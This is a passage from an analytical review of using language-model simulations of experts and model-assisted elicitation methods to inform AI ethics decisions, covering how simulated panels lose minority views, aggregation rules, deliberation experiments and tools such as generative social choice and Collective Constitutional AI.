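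2. Some knowledge is easier to get from certain social positions. People who have worked together to understand and resist the way others treat their group may recognise harms that outsiders miss. (Belonging to the group isn't enough on its own.)
3. People who disagree expect reasons from one another. Each side looks for evidence for its own view and for mistakes in the other's, so the group ends up with more evidence than it would have if everyone agreed.
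4. Disagreement is also evidence about how reliable a judgment is. Someone who is sure that a hate-speech filter works should become less sure on learning that a trusted colleague has doubts.
5. Developers usually have people judge alone, then take a majority vote or an average. Nobody has to give reasons or answer objections, and the final label doesn't show that anyone dissented. Recruiting a more varied group or improving the voting rule can't fully make up for this.

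Fazelpour and Fleisher give the example of an evaluator who spots a privacy risk in a model's output because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine it with. Her colleagues might change their minds if she could explain this to them. But if she works alone, she looks like an outlier, and a majority vote removes her judgment.

They expect these benefits mainly in tasks that are complex, uncertain or dependent on local knowledge. For routine tasks, they think differences in background may matter little. They also accept that disagreement takes time and causes friction, and suggest limiting who discusses what with whom, or asking people to write down their reasons.

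The third step is the hardest to apply to values. Some of the evidence for it comes from groups solving the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The puzzle has a correct answer, and once one person explains it, the others can see that it is right. Philosophers arguing about eating meat don't reach agreement this way. Most of philosophers' positions hardly moved between the two PhilPapers Surveys, even though they kept arguing.

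The fourth step doesn't depend on debate settling anything, and it partly answers the case for an aggregate. A system may have to choose one action, but it usually has more than two options. The care robot could ask the man what he wants, or wait ten minutes and check on him again. Suppose ten experts all rate telling the family at 0, on a scale where positive numbers mean support. On a second panel, five rate it +5 and five rate it −5. Both panels average 0, but half of the second panel thinks telling the family is seriously wrong, which is a reason to prefer a cautious option.

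The same reasoning applies to agreement. Fazelpour and Fleisher point out that a conclusion has better support if people reach it by different routes than if they all reason alike. A simulated panel could reach the same conclusion as real experts without giving it this support, because models tend to return to the same few ideas. When Kirsten and colleagues repeatedly asked frontier models to write about a famous physicist, the models named only about 6 percent of the people on the study's reference list.

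### When a minority decides the outcome

Even someone who wants only an aggregate needs to know how experts divide. One influential way of combining moral views treats uncertainty about which theory is right like uncertainty about facts. It gives each theory a credence, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much confidence to have in it. The value of an act is then

V(a) = Σ c(t) × t(a)

where c(t) is the credence in theory t and t(a) is how good or bad the act is according to that theory. The credences add up to 1, and the agent chooses the act with the highest value. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness. In AI research, the credences often stand for the share of people who favour each theory.

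Suppose 80 percent of experts rate an act +1, 20 percent rate it −10, and doing nothing is worth 0. The act's value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2, so the system shouldn't do it. If a simulation understates the minority at 5 percent, the value becomes 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = +0.45, and the system goes ahead. The system makes the wrong decision even though the simulation has the majority view right and its answers match at least 80 percent of the experts.

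In this example, the decision changes when the minority falls below one in eleven, or about 9 percent. If the minority rated the act −100, the threshold would be about 1 percent. A minority that objects more strongly can be smaller and still decide the outcome, but simulations tend to leave out small minorities.

The models that answered as philosophers lost enough variety that a decision based on their answers could change. Suppose a simulation reduced the variance of an 80–20 split as much as those models did on the average question. The smallest reduction among the models, a factor of 1.4, would shrink the minority to about 13 percent and leave the decision unchanged. The largest, a factor of 2.4, would shrink it to about 7 percent and change the decision. Asking 40 randomly chosen experts instead would give the right decision about 97 percent of the time.

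Critics see this sensitivity to minorities as a flaw in the rule. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms. The room on the right contains one person who will die without help. The room on the left has a 50 percent chance of containing four people. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory that favors left, rating it at −1 and right at −2. It has a credence of 0.01 in a theory of absolute duties that rates left at −10,000 and right at −1,000. Weighted by credence, the totals are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right because of a theory that almost none of the people it answers to accept.

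Szabo and colleagues propose replacing the average with a trimmed mean or a median. A standard trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the weight at each end before averaging. The median is the rating in the middle once the ratings are in order. Here is what each rule gives for the panel of experts:

| | Real panel (80–20) | Simulated panel (95–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | −1.2 | +0.45 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping 10% at each end | −0.375 | +1 |
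| Median | +1 | +1 |

With the median, the simulation's error makes no difference. But when there are only two different ratings, the median is always the majority's rating, however bad the act is by everyone else's values. A developer who uses the median can tolerate a simulation that leaves out minorities because she has already decided not to count them. With the other two rules, she needs the simulation to get the size of the minority about right.

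### Are shares of experts probabilities?

The calculation assumes that if 20 percent of experts object, there is a 20 percent chance that the objection is correct. Those two numbers would match only by coincidence. Experts read the same books and often trained in the same departments, so 80 people who agree aren't 80 independent pieces of evidence. The share who object also depends on who counts as an expert. Most philosophers aren't theists, but most specialists in philosophy of religion are. A developer could therefore change the share by redefining the panel, which would give nobody a reason to change their mind about God.

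A developer could reply that the shares are like votes rather than probabilities, and are a fair way to divide influence among people who disagree. This reply avoids having to say what the numbers are evidence for, but fairness is a better reason to count the people a system affects than to count philosophers.

Szabo and Modgil's objection is that the right weights depend on the situation. People usually give opinions on simplified dilemmas in which the outcomes are certain. In their version of the robot story, a hospital is on fire in a country under military blockade. One room contains a patient and the other contains insulin that could save many people if the blockade continues. The robot calculates that saving the insulin is better, but it is a small machine with little time, and its prediction about the blockade is unreliable. Szabo and Modgil argue that it should give less weight to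 theories that depend on predicting outcomes, even if most people favour those theories. In an unfamiliar situation, it might instead need to give less weight to theories based on rules, because nobody wrote the rules with that situation in mind.

They therefore let the weights differ from one act to another, which means the system can choose an act that every theory ranks lower. Suppose one theory rates act A at 10 and act B at 9, and another rates A at 2 and B at 1. Both prefer A. If the first theory is unreliable about A, its weight might be 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, with the second theory getting the rest. Then A scores 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and B scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, so the system chooses B. Szabo and Modgil don't think this is necessarily a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. A critic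 could instead take it as a reason not to vary the weights by act. Either way, a perfect count of expert opinion wouldn't settle what weights to use.

The ratings are also a problem, because the minority's −10 means something only if everyone is using the same scale. The decision changes at −4, so if the same people had expressed the same objection as −2, the expected value would have been +0.4 and the system would have gone ahead. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) distinguishes theories whose ratings are comparable with one another, theories that each use their own scale, and theories that only rank acts. The expected value rule needs the first kind. Szabo and colleagues note that rescaling every theory to the same range wouldn't be neutral, because more really is at stake under some theories, such as those that forbid torture whatever the consequences.

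Surveys of experts rarely contain this information. In the PhilPapers Survey, a philosopher can reject the view that capital punishment is permissible, but she can't say whether she thinks it is a minor wrong or an atrocity. A silicon sample that reproduced every answer exactly would have the same gap. The calculation still illustrates how losing a minority can reverse a decision, but a developer shouldn't use these numbers to run a system.

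### Suppose the imitation were exact

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) argues that something would still be missing even if a model gave each expert's exact answer, with the same reasons and the same doubts.

Agnew and colleagues reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants with models, including three commercial products. Fourteen mentioned speed or scale, eight cost, eight more diverse data, and six protecting participants from harm. Agnew and colleagues list several practical obstacles, such as invented facts and a poor grasp of minority opinions, and accept that better models might overcome them. Their main objection is that replacing participants with simulations shifts power from the participants to the developer. A person who takes part in developing a system can withhold her data, drop out, complain, or report the developer to a regulator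 or a journalist, and her simulation can do none of this.

They draw on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who held that representing people means acting in their interest and being responsive to them. In ordinary politics, representation requires authorisation, which means that the people choose who speaks for them, and accountability, which means that they can object to what their representative does and replace him. A perfect forecast of an election would predict the winner, but a country that used it to skip the election would take away its citizens' power to decide and leave them no way to show that the forecast was wrong.

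This argument is strongest for the people a system affects, especially groups that developers have excluded or exploited in the past. It is weaker for experts, because a developer usually consults philosophers for their knowledge, not because they are entitled to a share of the decision. She doesn't need permission to use a philosopher's published arguments, whether the philosopher is living or, like Kant, dead.

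An expert on an ethics panel, though, can refuse to sign its report, or resign and say why. The panel's approval is trustworthy partly because its members could have refused and would have to answer for a bad decision. A simulated panel can produce a dissenting report, but the developer can delete it and run the simulation again.

Agnew and colleagues also argue that substituting models for human participants undermines understanding. They imagine a researcher studying which of two web designs people prefer. An alien wanders into the laboratory and presses some buttons, and the computer records a preference for the first design. The researcher has no reason to believe the alien preferred anything. With human participants, she can assume that they pressed the button for reasons similar to those she would have had. This is a good objection to treating a model's answers as its own opinions.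 It is weaker if the answers are used only as clues to what people think, since a thermometer can measure a fever without having one. But the researcher has to know that the model is accurate, and she has to ask people to find that out on a new question.

### Measuring opinion and forecasting it

That dependence on people is easier to see if we separate measuring an opinion from forecasting it. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, says that a measurement must be tied to something that exists and can be quantified, while a forecast predicts a result that hasn't happened yet. He has no objection to forecasting with a model. Many experts predict elections from economic growth and the president's approval rating, without asking anyone how they will vote, and the vote count shows whether they were right. He also reports that language models have predicted the results of new economics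 experiments surprisingly well. In his view, researchers' disagreements are all about measurement and what the numbers mean.

A silicon sample of ethicists is a forecast of what a survey of ethicists would find. Even if the forecast is accurate, only the survey's results would have been different if the ethicists had changed their views last month. Agnew and colleagues give the example of a model trained on text from before 2018, which wouldn't predict how social media users' concerns about privacy changed after March of that year. An imitation that is perfect today therefore has to be checked later against a new survey.

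Recht also doubts that surveys measure anything very definite, because nobody has a satisfactory account of what public opinion is. Expert opinion has a similar problem. When a developer asks philosophers whether a new kind of AI system could have interests, many have no view until they think about it. The trolley experiments show how much answers can depend on the order of the cases. An exact imitation would have to give 54 percent after one order and 73 percent after the other, and the developer would still have to decide which to use.

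### What happens when people argue

Experts also sometimes change their minds when they hear each other's reasons. The two education experts who labelled tutoring messages, for example, settled their disagreements by talking. An exact copy of their first answers would have included the disagreements but not what they later agreed on.

A model that was exact in every respect would also reproduce the outcome, because it would respond to each argument as the real expert would. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) has the most direct evidence on whether current models come close, though it comes from citizens' assemblies, which bring ordinary people together to discuss a public issue. The study used groups of five model agents and the topics of 12 real assemblies, such as climate policy and health care. It had 1,980 runs across 11 configurations of models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude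 Opus 4.5. In two-thirds of the runs, the agents talked for two rounds and filled in the assembly's survey before and after. In the rest, they took the survey twice without talking.

Flechtner measured diversity as the average distance between two participants' survey answers:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.78 | 17.57 | −1.21 |
| Models told to deliberate | 6.56 | 6.93 | +0.37 |
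| Models also told how to deliberate well | 6.51 | 6.77 | +0.26 |

The models started with about a third of the human diversity, and their answers moved slightly apart instead of closer together. Mixing models from different companies raised the starting diversity only to about 9.5. Yet the models scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of how respectful and well justified a discussion is, and people in a different set of discussions scored 2.98. Someone who read only the transcripts might think the models had deliberated as well as people do.

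Convergence isn't always a good sign, since people may give in to social pressure. Flechtner also used the Deliberative Reason Index, which compares how far two people agree about the relevant considerations with how far they agree about policies. Each kind of agreement is measured as a correlation, and the index is 1 minus twice the average gap between the two. If two people's views have a correlation of −0.5 on both, the gap is 0 and they get a perfect score of 1, because they disagree about policies as much as their reasons would lead one to expect. Human assemblies gained 0.099 on this index, while models told how to deliberate well gained 0.029, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.004 to 0.076.

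The low starting diversity is the less surprising result, because in most groups the five agents were copies of one model with the same instructions, at temperature 0. In a pilot closer to a silicon sample of experts, Flechtner sorted real participants into five clusters by their views, wrote a persona prompt for each, and ran 60 discussions on three topics. Starting diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level, partly because every cluster got one persona, whether it contained 14 people or one.

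The discussions still differed from those among people. In the human assemblies, agreement rose more on policies (by 0.104) than on considerations (by 0.077). Among the personas, agreement rose on considerations (by 0.066) but not on policies (−0.008). Flechtner concludes that the models tend to adjust their considerations to fit their policy preferences. The figures don't establish that, since the policy rankings could have stayed the same for other reasons, such as an instruction in the prompt for each persona to hold its viewpoint consistently.

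Human diversity fell by only about 6 percent, so the contrast is between small changes. The experiment also can't show how philosophers would differ from models, because philosophers have usually heard the main arguments already and may be harder to persuade than citizens new to a topic. But the experiment is a reason not to assume that real people would have reached the same conclusion as a simulated debate.

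### Using a forecast without claiming to represent anyone

Defenders of simulated experts can accept nearly all of this. They can say that they are only predicting what philosophers would say, not measuring opinion or speaking for philosophers, and that people often act on predictions about others. For example, a minister who expects doctors to object to a reform may change it before announcing it. In doing so she doesn't represent the doctors, who can still object.

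Suppose a developer uses a model that predicts a fifth of ethicists would strongly oppose a draft rule. She reads the published arguments against the rule, finds one convincing and rewrites it. She doesn't need anyone's authorisation to do this, and she remains accountable for the result. Flechtner similarly distinguishes a tool, which leaves people the authority to judge what counts as a good reason, from a participant, whose contributions carry weight of their own. He thinks current models are suitable only as tools.

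The reply works as long as the decision can be defended without mentioning the simulated experts. The developer can defend her new rule by giving the argument that convinced her. If the model had predicted no opposition and she had kept the old rule for that reason, her only defense would have been a claim about what ethicists think, and she would have had to ask them to find out whether it was true.

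## How can models help real experts state their views?

A developer who asks real philosophers for their views still has to interview them, record their answers and summarise the results. A language model can do much of the interviewing and summarising, while every recorded view still comes from a philosopher. Researchers have tried several such methods, mostly on members of the public, so how well they would work for specialists is partly a guess.

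### Letting the model ask the questions

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people for five minutes and then predict their judgments. They call the method generative active task elicitation (GATE). Each of the 388 participants considered one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up cases for the person to judge. Afterwards, the person and the model separately judged a set of new cases.

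All three kinds of questioning made the model's predictions of people's views on stealing bread more accurate than before the interview. A simpler alternative is to have people write a paragraph about their views and give that to the model. Yes-or-no questions worked better than these paragraphs on all three subjects, but for stealing bread the sample was too small to rule out chance. Questions may help because people forget their own exceptions. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", and later accepted one that ended in ".edu".

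An interviewer can also change the views it is supposed to record. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing the final judgments of people whom GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had only written a paragraph. About the same share of each group said yes to each case. This is reassuring, but each method had only 20 to 30 participants per subject, so the comparison could have missed a modest shift on any one case. It would also miss shifts that cancelled out because the questions pushed some people toward yes and others toward no.

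The researchers also tried replacing the participants with personas played by GPT-4. The personas were good substitutes for people on articles and email addresses but not on moral reasoning, the subject on which a developer most needs real people.

However, GATE has a serious gap because participants never saw what the model had inferred about them. They could add as much detail as they liked during the interview, but a philosopher in their position couldn't point out any mistakes in what it inferred.

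### Letting people edit the record

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, added that step. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and had each choose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply, and wrote up the answer as a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied. About 97 percent ended up with a card, and 89.1 percent felt the process represented them well.

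The cards are much more specific than a word like "autonomy". For example, one participant wanted the chatbot to help the girl see her life through the eyes of someone older. But the interview favours a particular theory of what values are. Klingefjord and colleagues define them as criteria people use when making choices and care about for their own sake, which excludes rules and slogans. If a participant states a rule, the chatbot may ask what good thing the rule is meant to enable.

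That question is leading for some philosophers. A deontologist may think that killing an innocent person is wrong whether or not the prohibition enables anything good, and the question assumes that she is mistaken. She can edit the card's wording but not its format. The researchers found that people who began with ideological statements felt as well represented by their cards as everyone else did, but a specialist might be harder to satisfy.

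Next, the researchers studied how the values relate to one another. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. They then ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages. If people think B is wiser than A and D is wiser than B, D also gets part of the score that B got from A.

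Ranking values this way may let expertise emerge without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are. In 60 conversations, a participant said she had had or considered an abortion. These conversations produced 20 values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in about 13 of the conversations (22 percent). As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank results, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly. This is encouraging, but it concerns only one value and isn't evidence that the ranking preserved the disagreement across the 60 conversations.

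The stories are also a weak point because GPT-4 was instructed to make each move look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk but didn't measure it. A simple check would be to write each story in both directions and show the two versions to different people. If most people also think that moving from the "wiser" value back to the other one is a gain, the arrow reflects how the stories were written.

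About 4 percent of the time, a conflict couldn't be resolved, and the researchers left it out of the graph. That is reasonable because they wanted a training target, but a developer who wants to know where ethicists disagree would need those conflicts most.

### Giving each camp its own statement

A summary can instead contain several statements, so that opposing camps each get one. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) combine this idea with the mathematics of voting. They asked 100 US residents to write about abortion, which took a median of 26 minutes, and to rate five example statements. They then had GPT-4o write five new statements to represent the whole group.

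Their method guarantees some representation to groups that share a view. Each statement is assigned to 20 of the 100 people. If everyone in a group of 20 would rate the same possible statement at least "excellent", then at least one of them must be assigned a statement that he or she rates at least that highly. The same holds for every group of 20 and every rating level.

This guarantee is weak for a group of 20, because 19 of them could still get a statement they like less. But it protects larger groups well. If 60 people would all rate some statement "excellent", at most 19 of them can get a worse one, because any 20 who did would themselves be a group that the guarantee covers. At least 41 of the 60 therefore get a statement they consider excellent.

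The procedure that achieves this is simple:

1. Find the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the remaining people is as high as possible.
2. Assign it to the 20 people who rate it highest, and remove them.
3. Repeat until there are five statements.

To see why it works, take any 20 people who would all rate some statement "excellent". At the start of the first round in which the procedure removes any of them, all 20 are still there, so a statement with 20 "excellent" ratings is available. The procedure must choose one at least as good by that standard, so everyone it removes in that round, including anyone from the 20, gets a statement they rate at least "excellent".

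The number of statements determines how small a group can be and still be covered by the guarantee. In a panel of 100 philosophers who divided like those in the PhilPapers Survey, 18 would permit eating neither meat nor other animal products. A group needs 20 members if there are five statements and 17 if there are six, so the guarantee would cover these 18 with six statements but not with five.

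If a summary gives one statement to each side of an issue, readers may assume that the sides are about equal in size. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a sequel with the same main title, addresses this by limiting the summary's total length and requiring the space given to each opinion to reflect how many people hold it.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that the language model can predict exactly how each person would rate any statement and can find the best possible statement. Fish and colleagues tested both abilities. When they hid one of a participant's ratings and had GPT-4o predict it, the prediction was off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o put pairs of ratings in the right order 86.7 percent of the time. It also wrote statements that nearly always had close to the maximum rating from at least 20 people in a group of 80, but those ratings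 were its own predictions.

A third assumption is that opinions vary along only a few dimensions, such as religious versus secular. This matters for large groups, because a model can read only so much text at once. If opinions do vary this way, random samples of people are enough, and the guarantee holds with high probability. Without this assumption, a method that looks at a limited share of the people at a time might need a number of requests to the model that grows exponentially.

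Fish and colleagues tested the five statements on 100 new participants, comparing them with five that GPT-4o had written after simply reading all the original responses. For each set, they matched 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Ratings ran from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally").

| | Proportional method | Single request to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
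| Average rating of assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People rating it "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| People rating it below "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group rating one statement from the other set "exceptionally" and their assigned statement lower | 5 | 9 |

Both sets did well, partly because the researchers could match people to statements after seeing their ratings. The proportional method's advantage is modest, and the last row shows that it can miss a small group's view. Five people gave the highest rating to a statement that would criminalise abortion in all cases, and a lower rating to the statement they were assigned. The statement they preferred was in the simpler summary but not in the proportional one. A group of five is too small for the guarantee to cover, and the researchers also prompted the model to leave out anything that a member of the group it was writing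 for fundamentally disagreed with. A developer worried about small minorities of experts could miss this omission by looking only at the average rating of 5.31.

The 100 people whose opinions went into the summary never saw it, so they couldn't correct it. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend having participants vote on the summary and on one another's statements, and not adopting the summary if the votes reveal a large enough group that it failed to represent. Mistakes in the model's predictions can then still waste everyone's time, but they can't leave out a group of 20 unnoticed if some participant has stated that group's view.

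### Looking for common ground

Other methods are designed to find statements that nearly everyone can accept. The Habermas Machine, which Michael Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, produces a single statement for a group. According to Fish and colleagues, it uses a language model trained to write consensus statements, and it uses the Schulze method, a voting rule based on head-to-head comparisons, to combine rankings of the candidate statements. Participants preferred its statements to those human mediators proposed.

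That is a good result for a group that needs a joint statement, but it doesn't show that dissent survived. Suppose three of five ethicists slightly prefer draft A to draft B, while the other two think A permits something terrible. A wins the head-to-head comparison three to two, because the rule counts how many people prefer a draft and ignores how strongly. Flechtner objects more broadly that both the Habermas Machine and generative social choice assume a model can reliably integrate different perspectives, which his simulated assemblies give reason to doubt. This objection is weaker when the participants themselves vote on the result.

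People do more of the work in Collective Constitutional AI, a method first announced in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used it to write principles for a chatbot. They recruited 1,002 US adults, who proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online discussion platform. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, 275 statements remained.

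Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. A statement's score was the share of the first group who agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second. If 95 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other agreed, the score was 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The cut-off was 0.723, so at least 72.3 percent of each group had to agree with every principle.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this a kind of majority rule. The rule is stricter than that, since a majority can't impose a principle that a large minority group rejects. But the minority can't get its own principles adopted either. No position on eating meat would pass among philosophers, because the most popular one has only 48 percent support. Sorting people into more groups makes the rule stricter. A statement with 90 percent support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups but 0.66 with four, which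 is below the cut-off.

The public agreed on most statements. The median statement was about as divisive as a vote of 87 to 13. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that some of this agreement may come from vague wording. One principle was that the model should choose the response with the most good qualities. A Kantian and a utilitarian could both vote for that and still disagree about difficult cases.

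Participants had no further input after they voted. Researchers, not a model, then merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. They tried to change as little as possible, but merging can create a principle that nobody voted on. For example, they combined a statement asking for "thoughtful and truthful answers" with one asking for information "in an honest manner". A philosopher might support only one of these, because someone can honestly say something false or mislead people with a true statement.

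Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The two were about equally capable, and the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. However, its answers to opinion questions were slightly less representative of Americans at every point on the political spectrum, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. The researchers had no direct measure of whether it followed the principles, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between them. *C3AI* (2025) notes that more research was needed on how well such models follow specific principles.

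OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme helped fund both the moral graph and generative social choice studies.

### What philosophers said about talking to models

The best evidence on how specialists might react comes from Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*. They interviewed 21 professional philosophers at 14 American universities, and let those with little experience of language models try GPT-4 during the interview. Some philosophers thought models were useful for teaching undergraduates or getting to know a topic, but none thought models could reliably help with the substantive parts of philosophy. The philosophers called models "boring", "anodyne", "bland" and "cowardly".

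The philosophers complained that the models presented all sides of a question without judging any of them, and responded to challenges by apologising rather than addressing the objection. It was also easy to talk a model into contradicting itself. Several philosophers wanted the models to ask questions too, and one compared the experience to an interview in which only the human asks questions.

These philosophers wanted a partner to think with, which is a different job from recording their views. An interviewer should usually keep its opinions to itself, so a model's neutrality is less of a problem here. Evasiveness and a lack of curiosity are more serious, because an interviewer has to notice unclear answers and ask about them. Developers can fix some of these problems with instructions, as GATE did by telling GPT-4 to ask questions. The philosophers were describing models from 2024 or earlier,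 and newer ones may do better.

Blandness is also a problem for summaries. In early tests, Fish and colleagues found that some of GPT-4o's statements took no position and merely called abortion a sensitive and controversial topic. They added a filter to catch such statements, though it had nothing to remove in the final trial.

Ye and colleagues point out that a change in wording that looks trivial to a layperson can alter a philosopher's meaning. A fluent draft makes such changes easy to accept. Flechtner cites Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), who found that writing with a language model makes people's language more uniform. So if 40 philosophers each approve a draft by the same model, their statements may be more alike than their views.

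### Consulting a divided profession

A developer could reduce these risks by combining parts of the methods. Suppose she wants 40 ethicists' views on a draft rule about when a chatbot may deceive someone. She could have them write their positions before they see any text from a model, so that she has a record in their own words. She could then use the model to question each ethicist about unclear points and difficult cases. Each ethicist would correct the model's summary of their view.

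Next, the model could propose a set of statements that covers the whole panel's views. Each ethicist would say which statement comes closest to her view and what it leaves out. If none fits, she could add her own. With only 40 people, there is no need to drop positions that few of them hold. The developer could also have a human interview a few randomly chosen ethicists to see whether the model's questions lead people toward particular answers.

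If each ethicist spent as long on the first step as the participants in the abortion study did, the step would take about 17 hours between them. A model can save the developer many hours of interviewing and drafting, but may not save the ethicists much time. Several of the philosophers Ye and colleagues interviewed said that thinking a problem through is the part of their work that can't be sped up.

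## Which uses of simulated experts are inappropriate?

Using simulated experts is inappropriate when errors in the simulation would affect the result and nobody would catch them in time. Simulations tend to overstate how much experts agree, leave out the views of small minorities and attribute views to the wrong people. Even if the simulated answers are accurate, it is inappropriate to present them as a report of what experts think when nobody has asked any experts.

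### Four questions to ask first

1. Does the result depend on how much experts disagree, on small minorities, or on which views the same people hold together? Simulations get these wrong more often than they get typical opinion wrong.
2. Is the subject contested or new? Experts have more disagreement to lose on a contested subject, and a model has less text to learn from on a new one.
3. Will anyone present the output as what experts think, or treat it as binding?
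4. Will real experts' answers check the output before it matters?

The check matters most, because it lets real people correct what the simulation proposes. But it must be able to find the likely errors. Suppose the developer shows ethicists five positions from a simulated panel and asks each to choose one. If the panel missed a sixth position, its supporters will choose the nearest alternative and the results will look complete. The ethicists therefore need a way to add positions. Another model cannot do all the checking, either. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) advise against relying only on language models to evaluate language models' work. They wrote as a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters.

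The table applies the questions to ten uses, assuming that the developer consults real experts only where the use itself involves them.

| Use | Depends on disagreement? | Contested or new? | Presented as expert opinion, or binding? | Checked by real answers first? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting that experts agree | Yes | Often | Yes | No | Inappropriate |
| Estimating the size of a minority | Yes | Often | Usually | No | Inappropriate |
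| Writing a model's principles | Yes | Often | Yes | No | Inappropriate |
| Producing training judgments on contested moral questions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Inappropriate |
| Replacing an ethics committee | Yes | Often | Yes | No | Inappropriate |
| Testing a questionnaire | Little | Sometimes | No | Yes | Appropriate |
| Collecting arguments to put to experts | Partly | Often | No | Yes | Appropriate |
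| Finding gaps in a draft | Little | Often | No | Yes | Appropriate |
| Predicting an incapacitated patient's wishes | Yes | Often | Often | Impossible | Disputed |
| Estimating risks | Yes | Often | Often | Sometimes | Disputed |

### Reporting what experts think

Agreement among simulated experts is weak evidence of agreement among real ones. Claude's recorded answers didn't vary on ten of the PhilPapers questions, including one on which philosophers split at least four ways. Suppose a developer asks a simulated panel about 50 questions that experts have settled and 50 that still divide them. If the panel is unanimous on all of the settled questions and 20 of the others, 20 of its 70 unanimous answers will falsely indicate a consensus.

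A simulation can be mistaken for a report of real opinion. In March 2026, Heartland Forward, an American policy think tank, published a "poll" on maternal health that the company Aaru had produced by simulating thousands of people. The news site Axios then reported that a majority of people trusted their doctors and nurses. According to The Straits Times' *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling*, an opinion piece by Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht, Axios didn't at first mention that the findings came from a simulation. Axios later added an editor's note and a clarification.

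The original document made this mistake easy. Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) calls the simulated people "respondents" and explains Aaru's method only at the end. It reports that nearly 60 percent of them had experienced complications during pregnancy or childbirth or were close to someone who had, although simulated people have no such experiences or relationships. It also claims that Aaru's approach avoids bias. A separate release from Heartland Forward describes the method as "surveying general-population adults".

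In the simulation, 52.6 percent of respondents trusted physicians and 52.1 percent trusted nurses. A three-point error could turn either majority into a minority, and Pew's simulated surveys were off by 12 points on average. Simulating more people wouldn't help. 50+1 (2026), a site that averages polls, points out that 50,000 simulated respondents contain no more information about public opinion than 500, because they are all draws from the same model. The site excludes polls from its averages if any of their respondents are simulated.

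Even if the figures had been right, the word "poll" would have misled readers, who take it to mean that someone asked people. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, raised a longer-term worry in an interview for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026). If political leaders learn what the public thinks from AI and then repeat it to the public, people's picture of their own society becomes partly artificial. A chatbot that tells millions of users what ethicists believe could do the same to their picture of expert opinion.

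### Estimating a minority

Using simulated experts to estimate the size of a minority is at least as risky as using them to report a consensus. *Answering the persona, not the person* compared simulated and real answers to ten survey questions. When asked how interested they were in politics, 65 percent of real people gave an answer other than the most common one, compared with 20 percent of Gemini's personas and 11 percent of GPT-5-mini's.

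A developer can't correct this by enlarging every minority by the same factor, because models also err in different directions. When asked whether most people can be trusted, Gemini's personas were about half a standard deviation less trusting than real people, and GPT-5-mini's were more trusting by about the same amount. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tested 18 models on Americans' policy opinions and found weaknesses in how the models represented subgroups and severe sensitivity to prompt wording.

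Researchers still need to ask people, even with better personas. Bang and colleagues designed theirs to restore variety, but still caution against replacing surveys with simulated samples, especially for groups under-represented in the training data. Rothschild and colleagues think simulations are probably least accurate for the populations that are most expensive to reach, where they would save the most money. Philosophers might be an exception because they publish so much, but small schools of thought within philosophy may not be. A random sample of real answers can correct a simulation's estimate, though for a small profession most of the information then comes from the sample.

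### Deciding in experts' place

When a developer bases a model's principles on a simulated panel of experts, the panel's errors affect every conversation the principles cover. A principle often depends on several claims, so it can be wrong even if the simulation correctly estimates expert support for each claim individually.

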